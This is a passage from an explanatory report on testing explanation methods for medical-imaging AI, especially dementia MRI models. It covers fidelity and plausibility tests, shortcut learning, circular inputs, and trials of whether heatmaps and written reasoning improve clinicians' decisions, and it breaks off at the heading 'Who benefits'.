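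Averaging also hides disagreement. For models A and B, the average values are 0.26 for memory, 0.24 for orientation, 0.09 each for judgement and bills, and 0.005 for age. Memory ranks first by a small margin, although the models disagree about whether it matters most. One model used age to raise the estimate and the other used it to lower the estimate, so the average makes age look irrelevant. Averaging heatmaps causes the same problem. If half the networks rely on the hippocampus and half on the ventricles, the average map will highlight both, even though no network used both.

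Averaging across explanation methods is harder to justify because their numbers have different meanings. Converting the numbers to ranks makes averaging possible, but the result no longer measures what either method measures. If SHAP ranks an input first and LIME ranks it last, both can be right, and an average rank in the middle hides this.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes changing the model instead, by training it for agreement between explanation methods as well as for accuracy. This could produce a model that is easier to explain. But agreement would then be weaker evidence that an explanation is right, because the developer trained the model to produce it. The developer would still have to test the explanations in another way.

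A tool can show an average without hiding the disagreement between models if it also shows the range. For the patient assessed by models A and B, it could show 0.22 to 0.30 for memory and 0.20 to 0.28 for orientation, with a note that the models disagree about which matters more. The neurologist would then know that the estimate depends mainly on her patient's cognitive ratings, and that she shouldn't rely on the order of memory and orientation.

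## Testing whether an explanation is true to the model and to the disease

A stable explanation may still fail in two separate ways. It may lack fidelity, meaning it misrepresents what the model used, or it may lack plausibility, meaning it conflicts with what doctors know about the disease. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, point out that an explanation can convince people whether or not it describes the model accurately. If a model relies on the wrong information, a faithful explanation should seem implausible to doctors.

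| | Looks right to a doctor | Looks wrong to a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The model relies on a shrunken hippocampus, and the heatmap highlights the hippocampus. | The model relies on the skull, and the heatmap highlights the skull. The developer should fix the model. |
| **Unfaithful** | The model relies on motion blur, but the heatmap highlights the hippocampus. The radiologist accepts a prediction based on blur. | The model relies on a shrunken hippocampus, but the heatmap highlights the skull. The radiologist may reject a good prediction. |

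A developer who sees a heatmap that highlights the skull can't tell whether to fix the model or the explanation method. If the model does use the skull, switching to a method with more convincing heatmaps would hide the problem, so it makes sense to test fidelity before plausibility, although the FDA researchers Lago and colleagues put plausibility first. Amengual-Alcover, Jaume-i-Capó and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, also want developers to test in sequence, because users' trust in an explanation is irrelevant if the explanation is unfaithful to the model.

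### Deleting and restoring inputs

If a model relies on part of an image, removing that part should change the prediction. *RISE* (2018) turns this idea into a score for heatmaps:

1. Rank the pixels by their attributions.
2. Turn the highest-ranked batch black, run the model again and record its output.
3. Repeat with the next batch until the whole image is black.
4. Plot the outputs against the share of the image removed, and measure the area under the curve.

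A small area is good because it means the output fell quickly. Suppose a model gives a scan a 0.90 probability of Alzheimer's disease, and a tester removes a quarter of the image at a time, starting with the highest-ranked pixels. With one heatmap's ranking, the probability falls to 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, which gives an area of 0.35. With another's, it falls to 0.85, 0.70, 0.30 and 0.10, which gives an area of 0.59. The first heatmap showed more accurately what the model needed. An insertion test instead restores the highest-ranked pixels first to an empty or blurred image, so a large area is good.

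A scan with blacked-out regions is unlike anything in the training data. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) notes that the model's output may change for that reason alone. Fluid looks dark on the usual brain MRI scans, so blacking out the hippocampus may also resemble severe shrinkage. The model's estimate could then rise when the tester deletes the most important region, and a faithful heatmap would get a bad score.

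More realistic changes reduce this problem. A tester can replace a region with the same region from a healthy person's scan. In *Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps*, Dyrba, Hanzig and colleagues (2021) simulated a 50% loss of grey matter inside a cube with 30-millimetre sides. They moved the cube around the brain and recorded how the estimated probability of Alzheimer's disease and the total attribution changed. This resembles disease more than blacking out a region does, but the cube is much larger than a hippocampus, so the test can't show whether the model responds to the hippocampus or to the tissue around it.

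*DBCE* (2023) smoothly deforms the whole scan until the prediction changes, producing a counterfactual scan that still looks like a brain. It then maps where tissue shrank or expanded.

Another solution is to train a model on the damaged images so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. The remove-and-retrain test from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) deletes the highest-ranked inputs from every image, trains a new model on what is left, and measures the loss of accuracy. The benchmark repeats the training five times for each method and each amount of deletion, which would take a lot of computation for 3D scans. The paper also notes that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a piece of information has been removed. If two recall tests always agree, deleting one will not lower the new model's accuracy, even if the original model relied on it entirely.

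More fundamentally, the retrained model is a different model from the one in the clinic. The test shows whether the deleted inputs held information that the remaining inputs could not replace. It does not show whether the clinic's model used the deleted inputs, which is what a neurologist needs to know.

The scores also favour blurry heatmaps, according to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023). In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation*, for example, Grad-CAM slightly outperformed the paper's own method, and the researchers suspected this was because Grad-CAM's maps are smooth. When they smoothed their own maps, the difference largely disappeared. A developer could therefore improve a heatmap's score by blurring it, even though blurring would make the hippocampus harder to tell from its surroundings. Amengual-Alcover and colleagues note that critics have found fidelity scores of this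 general kind unreliable.

### Randomising the model

A network's weights hold what it learned in training, so replacing them with random numbers erases anything it learned about the disease. A heatmap that was faithful to the trained network should then change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) developed this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

The weight test randomises the network one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output, and compares each new heatmap with the original. The label test shuffles the labels in the training data and trains a network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network can only guess the labels of new images. If its heatmaps resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels, the heatmaps don't depend on the relationship between images and labels.

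Grad-CAM passed both tests. So did the plain gradient, which shows how sensitive the prediction is to each pixel. Guided backpropagation failed. It is a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, and its heatmaps hardly changed however much of the network the researchers randomised. The heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. On a brain scan, an edge detector would outline the ventricles and the folds of the cortex, and a radiologist might find the result convincing.

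Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After the researchers randomised several of the network's layers, the outline of a bird was still visible in the heatmap. The ranking of pixels by the size of their attributions also stayed similar, but when the researchers took account of sign, the correlation with the original fell to about zero. The similarity comes from the baseline, since a pixel that matches it always gets an attribution of zero. If a developer uses a black baseline for a scan that shows only the brain on a black background, every attribution will fall inside the brain for any model, even an untrained one.

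A method can fail the weight test on one task and pass it on another. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task can confound the results. It used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted that object, and their maps looked different from the ones they produced for a network with random weights. The paper still agrees that nobody should use a method that ignores the model to debug it.

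Passing a randomisation test proves little, since a method that turned the model's weights into meaningless speckle would also give a different output when the weights changed. Failing is more informative. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that methods which fail these tests have still scored very well on other measures.

Results from photographs may not carry over to brain scans. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chakroborty, Colafranceschi and Liu (2025) ran the weight test on networks that distinguish Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing on 3D MRI. With ResNet-18, for both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, the heatmaps' pixel rankings before and after randomisation had a correlation of at least 0.60. With DenseNet, Grad-CAM did poorly, although it had passed on photographs. Developers should therefore run the test on their own network and scans.

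These results come from one scan of a person with Alzheimer's disease and one of a healthy person. Some of the agreement may come from the black background, if its pixels rank low whatever the model's weights are. Comparing only the pixels inside the brain would remove any effect of the background.

The same study shows how stability can mislead. On ResNet-18, the heatmaps from the two gradient methods changed very little when the researchers blurred the scan. Chakroborty and colleagues suggest that this stability is related to the methods' poor results in the weight test. A heatmap that depends mostly on the network's architecture would change little when the scan is blurred.

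### Planting a known cause

Nobody knows what the correct heatmap looks like for a real scan, but a developer can test an explanation method on a problem with a known answer. For example, the developer could take scans of healthy people, add a faint mark to the left temporal lobe in half of them, and train a network to distinguish the marked scans from the unmarked ones. If the network succeeds on new scans and fails when the mark is removed, it must be using the mark, so a good explanation method should highlight it.

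Amengual-Alcover and colleagues say that such tests can identify incorrect methods but can't confirm that a method is correct. A small mark in one place is much easier to find than Alzheimer's disease, which affects many connected regions to different degrees. A method that finds the mark may still misjudge how much each of two shrunken hippocampi contributed to the model's prediction.

Developers can make the test more useful by deliberately introducing faults they are worried about. For example, they could add motion blur to most of the Alzheimer's scans and little to the others, then see whether the explanations reveal the fault. Heatmaps probably wouldn't, since blur affects the whole image and shows most clearly at the edges of structures, including the hippocampus. If reviewers can't pick out the faulty model from the heatmaps, then heatmaps won't protect patients from this shortcut.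 A better safeguard would be to measure blur directly and check whether the model's Alzheimer's predictions rise with it among healthy people.

### Comparing heatmaps with what is known about the disease

Plausibility tests compare an explanation with an outside standard. The simplest standard for Alzheimer's disease is a list of brain regions that usually shrink. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* reviews three studies using heatmaps based on backpropagation, and all three identified the hippocampi and other parts of the temporal lobe as important.

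*Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Böhle, Eitel and colleagues, 2019) proposed using this method on Alzheimer's MRI. The heatmaps differed between patients, with one emphasising the temporal lobe and another the frontal lobe. This variation may reflect real differences in how the disease affects people. It also makes a fixed list of regions a poor standard for judging an individual's heatmap, because the frontal heatmap would score badly even if it was right about that patient.

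Region size also affects how regions rank by total attribution. Two hippocampi of 3 cubic centimetres each make up about 0.5% of a brain of 1,100 cubic centimetres. If they receive 3% of the total attribution, they have more than five times what an even spread would give them, but a large frontal region with 6% will rank above them. Dividing each region's total by its volume corrects for this.

Chakroborty and colleagues ranked regions by their share of the total. For the Alzheimer's scan, DenseNet's leading regions were in the frontal and temporal lobes, and ResNet-18's were mainly frontal. The hippocampus was not among the top six for either network. They nonetheless concluded that the findings "align closely with the established medical literature". They suggested several reasons for the hippocampus's absence from the top six, including its small size, the patient's age of 85 and the way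 the brain atlas they used divides the temporal lobe.

Any of these may be right. But the researchers also found the healthy person's heatmap reasonable, because the frontal lobe, the cerebellum and the areas that control movement all contribute to normal thinking. It's hard to name a region that would have counted against the model. A plausibility test needs a standard that the explanation could fail, such as "the hippocampus must receive at least three times its even share in 80% of typical patients". The developer should set that standard before looking at any heatmaps.

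The model's accuracy is also uncertain because Chakroborty and colleagues divided their 1,300 ADNI scans at random into training and test sets without keeping each person's scans together. As in the EEG study, the model may therefore have done well partly by recognising individuals, and the heatmaps may partly show what makes their brains recognisable.

In *A Quantitative Evaluation Protocol for Assessing the Clinical Usefulness*, Chakroborty and Liu (2026) later replaced the top-six list with a score that weights each region by its importance in Alzheimer's disease. They found differences between explanation methods that visual inspection and the usual overlap measures often miss. On DenseNet, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation agreed best with the known disease pattern, while Grad-CAM++ agreed poorly and was unstable.

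The two gradient methods are the ones whose heatmaps changed little after randomisation on ResNet-18. The networks differ, so this doesn't prove that the best-scoring heatmaps are unfaithful, but a hospital still shouldn't choose a method by its anatomical score alone. A heatmap that mostly follows the anatomy of the scan could score well whatever the model has learned. A simple control would be to score heatmaps from an untrained network too. If they score nearly as well, the anatomical score is weak evidence about the trained network.

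Other studies use a standard drawn from many groups of patients. Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2022), in *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns*, compared heatmaps with a map from a large meta-analysis of brain-imaging studies and found that the heatmaps captured the reported pattern. This is a stricter test than picking out familiar regions by eye, because the meta-analysis map exists before the heatmaps do. But that map shows the average difference between groups, and a classifier needs only enough of that difference to separate them. A model could be accurate while ignoring half of the affected regions, and a faithful heatmap would then overlap only partly with the meta-analysis map.

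Experts can also outline the abnormal areas on each scan, which allows for differences between patients. Singh, Brima and colleagues (2025), in *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment*, note that this is slow and expensive. The experts should outline the areas before they see the heatmaps, or the heatmaps may influence where they look. Two experts should outline each scan, because a heatmap can't be expected to agree with one radiologist better than a second radiologist does.

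Tissue examined after death provides the most direct standard. For people who had an MRI shortly before they died, a tester could compare the heatmap with the amount of tau and cell loss in each brain region. This would also reveal when the clinician's label was wrong. However, few people would qualify, and most would have been in the late stages of disease, when a tool is least needed.

Parkinson's disease offers a clearer target, because the loss of dopamine signal should appear in the basal ganglia. But an overlap score for that region could easily miss the background noise that influenced the SPECT model described earlier. A better test would also penalize attribution outside the head, or swap the backgrounds of normal and abnormal scans to see whether the predictions change. The swap tests the model directly, without relying on a heatmap.

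### Adding brain measurements to heatmaps

A neurologist can't tell from a heatmap that highlights the hippocampus whether the hippocampus is small, so Singh and colleagues combined heatmaps with brain measurements. They used 3,253 MRI scans from six cohorts and trained a network to separate three groups: healthy people, people with Alzheimer's dementia or memory-related MCI, and people with frontotemporal dementia.

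For each region, they calculated the attribution per unit of volume, the volume of the tissue and the thickness of the cortex. They then expressed each figure as a W-score:

W = (observed value − expected value) / spread among healthy people

A W-score measures how far a patient's value is from the value expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and brain size, scanned at the same magnetic field strength. It is expressed in standard deviations of healthy people's differences from their own expected values. A hippocampal volume with a W-score of −2 is two standard deviations smaller than expected.

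With the figures side by side, the neurologist can check one against the other. If the hippocampus has a high attribution but a normal volume, the model may be responding to something other than shrinkage, and she would have good reason to look at the scan again.

Singh and colleagues assessed the combination by grouping patients with similar scores and checking how well the groups matched the diagnoses, with and without the brain measurements. They also asked four radiologists and two neurologists about the explanations. The grouping test doesn't measure fidelity, because adding real measurements can separate patients better even if the heatmap is wrong. It also isn't fully independent of the diagnoses, because the researchers kept only scores associated with the diagnosis, which made the groups more likely to match it.

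*Constructing personalized characterizations of structural brain aberrations in patients with dementia* tested its heatmaps against both existing knowledge and later diagnoses. The heatmaps matched known brain changes in dementia, and they improved forecasts of which people with MCI would develop dementia, compared with the model's prediction alone. This is stronger evidence that the heatmaps contain information about the disease. A neurologist could trust them more as measurements, whether or not they accurately describe the model's reasoning.

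### The brain's outline as a shortcut

Before training a network on MRI scans, developers usually use software to remove the skull, eyes and other non-brain tissue. This step, called skull-stripping, is meant to stop the network from using irrelevant tissue. *A Low-Cost Three-Dimensional DenseNet Neural Network for Alzheimer’s Disease Early Discovery* reports heatmaps that sometimes highlighted the skull or areas outside the head. However, those heatmaps are weak evidence of what the network used, because they came from guided Grad-CAM, which failed Adebayo and colleagues' tests.

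In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) tested whether the remedy of removing the skull from scans creates a shortcut of its own. They took 990 ADNI scans from 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex, and kept each person's scans in a single set. They prepared the scans with and without the skull, and also made versions in which every point brighter than a threshold became white and the rest black. They trained the same small network up to 30 times on each version and made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation.

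| Version of the scan | Accuracy, whole head | Accuracy, skull-stripped | Heatmap correlation with reference, whole head | Heatmap correlation with reference, skull-stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal greyscale | 71.1% | 81.6% | 0.13 | 1 (the reference) |
| Black and white, low threshold | 62.5% | 78.1% | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Black and white, high threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% | 0.23 | 0.51 |

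With the skull removed, the low threshold leaves little more than a white silhouette of the brain, yet the network's accuracy fell by only 3.5 percentage points. Its accuracy evidently depended very little on detail inside the brain. In the reference model's heatmaps, most of the attribution lay along the edge of the tissue. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that skull-stripping creates an artificial outline that the network uses as a shortcut.

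Accuracy ranged from 62.5% to 81.6% across the versions, although the paper's abstract describes performance as stable across all of them. It was stable only among the skull-stripped scans and the whole-head scans with the high threshold. That last version reached 78.0% without skull-stripping, and its heatmaps included the ventricles and hippocampus. A network can therefore do fairly well without the artificial outline. The heatmaps support the conclusion less firmly than the accuracy figures do, because the brightest tenth of the attribution in the silhouette model overlapped with that of the reference model by only 0.15.

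It is debatable whether the outline is a shortcut. Brains shrink in Alzheimer's disease, so their outline is partly evidence of disease, but it is poor evidence of which disease because brains also shrink with age and in other dementias. The skull-stripping software may also make different errors at the edges of shrunken brains, which the network could be detecting. The experiment can't separate these possibilities. Running a second skull-stripping program on the same scans would help, since a patient's disease doesn't depend on the software. If the model's predictions change, it has learned something about the first program.

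An earlier paper from the same group, *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning*, tried to correct the network during training by steering its attributions towards the brain. This raised balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) from 74.3% to 86.2% on whole-head scans roughly aligned to a standard brain. Skull-stripping the same scans gave 79.5%. But if a network has been trained to produce heatmaps inside the brain, those heatmaps are no longer evidence that it ignores the skull. To test that, the developer would have to alter the skull in the scans and see whether the prediction changes.

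The paper also tested an ordinary statistical model that used the volumes of the whole brain, the grey matter and the ventricles. The model reached 82.0%. If a network mainly measures how much the brain has shrunk, a neurologist may learn as much from three numbers that have normal ranges and that she can check as from the network's heatmap.

### Scanners and hospitals

Scanners from different manufacturers produce slightly different images of the same brain. Tinauer and colleagues cite repeated findings that the scanner, the scanning protocol and the processing software all affect image features and classifier behaviour. Corrections for these differences can leave some behind if developers apply them badly.

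A model can use differences between scanners as a shortcut when they are linked to the diagnosis. Suppose a specialist clinic supplies 500 scans, 80% from people with Alzheimer's disease, and a research centre with another scanner supplies 500, 20% from people with the disease. A model that recognises only the scanner will be right 80% of the time. It will be just as accurate on new scans from the same two places, but in a hospital with a single scanner it will be unable to tell who has the disease.

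Heatmaps are poorly suited to catching a model that relies on scanner differences, because a scanner affects the contrast of the whole image. If the model detects that contrast at the border of the hippocampus, a faithful heatmap will highlight the hippocampus, and a doctor might wrongly conclude that it has shrunk. In the terms used by Rizzo and colleagues, the evidence would be accurate but the doctor's interpretation of it would be wrong.

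Direct tests work better. The developer can measure accuracy within each scanner separately, where recognising the scanner doesn't help. In the example, the model would give everyone at the clinic the same answer and fail to separate patients from healthy people. The developer can also scan a few volunteers on both machines and compare the model's estimates for each person.

### When the inputs contain the answer

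An explanation can pass every test described so far and still be useless, like the one that only repeated a neurologist's own CDR memory rating. If clinicians relied on the same interviews for the ratings and the diagnoses, a model trained on both learns to predict the diagnosis from the ratings. Its explanation looks medically right because the model has learned how clinicians assigned the diagnosis.

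Data from Tinauer and colleagues' study show how strong this effect can be, although the study didn't use the CDR as an input. At the start, 295 participants had an overall CDR rating on record. All 111 with Alzheimer's disease were rated above zero, compared with only 13 of the 184 healthy people. The rule "anyone above zero has Alzheimer's disease" would be right for 96% of them, far better than any of the MRI networks. But it would also label someone with Lewy body dementia as having Alzheimer's disease, and it works here only because the study excluded such people.

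The same doubt applies to the models of Guillén and Frias-Martinez, whose stable rankings put ratings of cognition and daily function at the top. Removing the ratings and retraining would show how much the accuracy depends on them, but a large fall wouldn't prove circularity, because the ratings also contain real information about the patient. A better test would be to compare the same model's predictions with amyloid scans or autopsy results. If the model agrees with clinicians 95% of the time but predicts those results no better than the clinicians did, it has added nothing to their judgement.

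Whether the CDR is a fair input therefore depends on what the tool predicts. Using it is circular if the tool names the patient's current condition, but reasonable if the tool predicts an amyloid result, which no interview determines. Predicting decline over several years falls in between, because another clinician will use a later CDR interview to decide whether the person has declined. Someone already close to the cutoff could cross it because of a small change or a slightly stricter interviewer.

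Administrative codes among the inputs, such as the version of the form used at a visit, raise a related problem. The version depends on the date of the visit, so if a study recruited more healthy people in later years, the version will help predict the diagnosis without containing any information about the brain. If the new form came with new diagnostic rules, using the code is also circular, because it indicates which rules the clinician followed.

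A code for the language of a test is harder to judge than a code for the form version. It may help the model allow for someone who took a memory test in her second language, but it may equally identify a clinic that mostly refers people with advanced disease. To see how a code affects the estimate, a developer can change only that code in a patient's record and run the model again. Changing the form version should never change the estimate. Changing the language code may do so, but then the developer needs to show that the model is at least as accurate within each language group with the code as without it.

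A reviewer may notice these codes because they look out of place in a list of reasons, but a CDR rating is easier to miss because it looks like it belongs there. To find circular inputs, a reviewer has to ask who recorded each input and when, and whether the person who made the diagnosis had seen it.

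## Testing whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

An explanation can be stable, faithful and plausible without improving clinicians' decisions, so researchers have to test this by giving clinicians cases and recording what they decide. The outcome that matters is appropriate reliance, which *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) defines as the ability to accept correct AI advice and reject incorrect AI advice.

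### Why more trust can mean worse decisions

Suppose a tool predicts which of 100 memory-clinic patients have amyloid, and it is right about 80 of them. One group of doctors sees only the predictions, and a similar group also sees explanations. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Doctor follows the model | Doctor overrules the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (80 patients) | Correct decision: 64 without explanations, 68 with | Wrong decision: 16 without, 12 with |
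| Model wrong (20 patients) | Wrong decision: 8 without, 16 with | Correct decision: 12 without, 4 with |

Doctors who see explanations follow the model for 84 patients instead of 72, so a questionnaire would probably show that they trust it more. But they are right about only 72 patients instead of 76, because the explanations also make wrong predictions more convincing. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls this risk the "white box paradox".

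The net effect of the explanations depends on how often the model is wrong. If the model were right about 95 patients and the doctors followed right and wrong predictions at the same rates as before, the explanations would add about five correct decisions and remove two. Researchers should report doctors' accuracy separately for right and wrong predictions, so that a hospital can estimate the effect for its own patients.

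Overruling a correct model also harms patients. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites controlled studies of second-opinion systems, published in 2026, in which clinicians failed to use good advice more often than they relied too heavily on the system, and this failure did more damage. An interface that only made doctors more suspicious could therefore make their decisions worse.

### What researchers usually measure

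Few studies collect enough information to fill in such a table. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, analysed 82 user studies and noted that most papers focus on understanding, trust and performance. Performance scores can hide over-reliance on the AI if researchers don't separate cases where its prediction was right from cases where it was wrong.

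The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) covered 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Twenty recorded clinicians' attitudes, most often trust, and 18 recorded what clinicians did with the AI's advice. Only two measured how often clinicians agreed with incorrect advice.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies of explanations for medical images. Thirty-three measured trust or confidence with a dedicated instrument such as a questionnaire, and 24 of those found that explanations increased it. Only six explicitly tested safety, for example by including misclassified cases, and two found an improvement. In one of the other four, clinicians accepted 86% of the deliberately wrong classifications.

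Questionnaires can also make clinicians look more cautious than they are. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites research in which clinicians expressed scepticism about AI advice but relied on it.

### A design that can answer the question

A sound study compares clinicians working alone, clinicians who see a prediction, and clinicians who see the same prediction with an explanation. The difference in results between the last two conditions is the effect of the explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used all three conditions, though with only eight clinicians.

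If a study doesn't test clinicians with the prediction alone, any benefit from the prediction is credited to the explanation. Ud Din and colleagues' review describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The 0.8 percentage point gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The review still uses the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% to count this study among 23 in which explanations had a positive effect on decisions, so that count probably overstates what explanations do.

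The neurosurgeons also went through the conditions in a fixed order, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Randomly assigning clinicians to different orders helps control for this. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) did so and also analyzed the first period alone, before anyone had seen a case twice. It found about the same benefit from AI as in the full analysis.

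A test of whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions must include some wrong predictions. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians saw only correct advice, so anything that made them agree more often, even a meaningless explanation, would have improved their accuracy. The paper acknowledges that wrong advice could have impaired their performance. A study without wrong predictions can show that explanations overcome reluctance to use a good tool, but not whether the explanations are safe.

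The errors in the test cases should resemble those the tool really makes, because neurologists would easily spot an absurd suggestion. For a dementia tool, they should include Lewy body disease labelled as Alzheimer's disease. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, the researchers designed six simulated intensive-care patients with sepsis and tested them on other doctors, who agreed with the intended safety ratings of the recommendations 93% of the time.

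Dementia studies should also score clinicians' answers against autopsy results or biomarkers. Otherwise, a neurologist who correctly recognises Lewy body disease could be marked wrong because the original clinical diagnosis missed it.

Researchers should record clinicians' accuracy, decision time, confidence and changes of mind. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, general practitioners diagnosed ten skin lesions, chose a management plan for each and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's suggestion, which was sometimes wrong, and decided whether to change their answers. Without the first answer, researchers cannot distinguish a doctor who was misled by the AI from one who would have made the same mistake alone.

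*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured automation bias among pathologists by comparing their initial judgements with their answers after seeing AI advice. Wrong advice overturned correct initial judgements at a rate of 7%, although the tool also improved performance. Higher confidence during AI-assisted decisions was associated with greater reliance on the AI, so a doctor's confidence doesn't necessarily mean the decision is correct.

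A low rate of harm can be misleading. In the lung pathology trial, pathologists made their own answers less accurate by adopting a wrong AI answer in 12 observations, or 0.2% of the total. That total includes all the cases in which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. If the AI had been wrong in 2% of observations, for example, one in ten of its wrong answers would have done harm.

### A randomised test of heatmaps

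*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the largest direct test of whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. It randomised 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause in each case.

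According to The Hospitalist, the first two of the nine cases came without AI to set the baseline, the next six came with AI predictions, and the last came with a clinical consultation. Three of the six AI cases used a standard model, and the other three used a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the participants also saw image-based explanations.

The clinicians' baseline accuracy was 73.0%.

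| What clinicians saw | Change from baseline, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased model caused an 11.3-point loss, much larger than the standard model's benefit. Explanations reduced the loss by 2.3 points, but the confidence interval runs from a 2.7-point worsening to a 7.2-point improvement. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that explanations did not mitigate the harm. More precisely, the trial found no reliable benefit but did not rule out a moderate one, although even a 7.2-point improvement would have offset only part of the loss.

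The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed the biased models responding to irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A heatmap that highlights the ribs instead of the lungs should make a doctor doubt a diagnosis of pneumonia, but many participants may not have noticed the problem or known what it meant. A neurologist could make the same mistake with a heatmap that highlights the skull instead of the brain, so a developer can't assume that a faithful explanation of a bad model will protect patients.

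A rough estimate from these figures is that such a tool does more harm than good once the model is biased for more than about 20% of patients without explanations, or about 33% with them. The intervals are wide, and reading a case description online isn't the same as treating someone. But a dementia model that mislabels most people with Lewy body disease could affect a substantial share of a clinic's patients.

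### Whether later studies agree

Later reviews also find no consistent benefit. Jackson and colleagues identified 13 studies that tested whether explanations change clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six (including the trial by Jabbour and colleagues) found no effect, and two found that explanations made performance worse. These counts give a small trial the same weight as a large one.

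The totals are mixed because explanations affected clinicians differently across the reviewed studies. In two studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept correct advice. In another two, clinicians trusted the AI less when it explained incorrect advice, as they would need to for explanations to work as a safeguard. But in three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept incorrect advice.

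More detailed explanations don't reliably improve clinicians' decisions. Ud Din and colleagues describe a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians in which increasing the level of explanation made the output harder to understand and lowered diagnostic accuracy. Trust didn't change significantly, so a questionnaire about trust would not have detected the harm.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* found that adding explanations to AI predictions raised the average balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%. Both conditions included AI predictions, so the statistically significant difference reflects the added explanations. However, only 34 of the dermatologists improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* found that AI support for diagnosing genetic syndromes from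 faces, including heatmaps and scores for each region, had little effect on overall diagnostic performance.

Written explanations have produced a more encouraging result, but it is hard to interpret. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups that diagnosed the same 20 cases. One group worked without AI. The other three saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis.

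Asking GPT-4 for its reasoning also made its diagnoses more accurate (80% correct, compared with 75% without reasoning), so some of the 7.2-point gain may come from better predictions. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, clinicians' accuracy was still higher with reasoning. When they included only cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, clinicians' accuracy was 94.0% with reasoning and 89.6% with the plain diagnosis, but the effect of reasoning was not statistically significant.

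The paper's figures on wrong diagnoses give little support for its further conclusion that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. When both the diagnosis and the reasoning were wrong, radiologists followed 30.4% of the diagnoses. With the plain output, they followed 25.0% to 30.6% of wrong diagnoses, depending on whether the brief accompanying text was correct. The reasoning may have helped mainly by making them more likely to accept correct diagnoses.

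Some of the best-known trials of language models can't show whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions, because they test access to AI, not explanations. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, and a 2026 trial in which AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. Neither trial separated the effect of the model's answer from the effect of its reasons.

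Results from studies that use case descriptions may also not hold in a hospital. Only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinical settings. Ud Din and colleagues describe a live emergency-department study in which 45 doctors received accurate predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps and did not change their diagnoses. The heatmaps caused no harm, but neither they nor the predictions had a measurable benefit.

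### Who benefits

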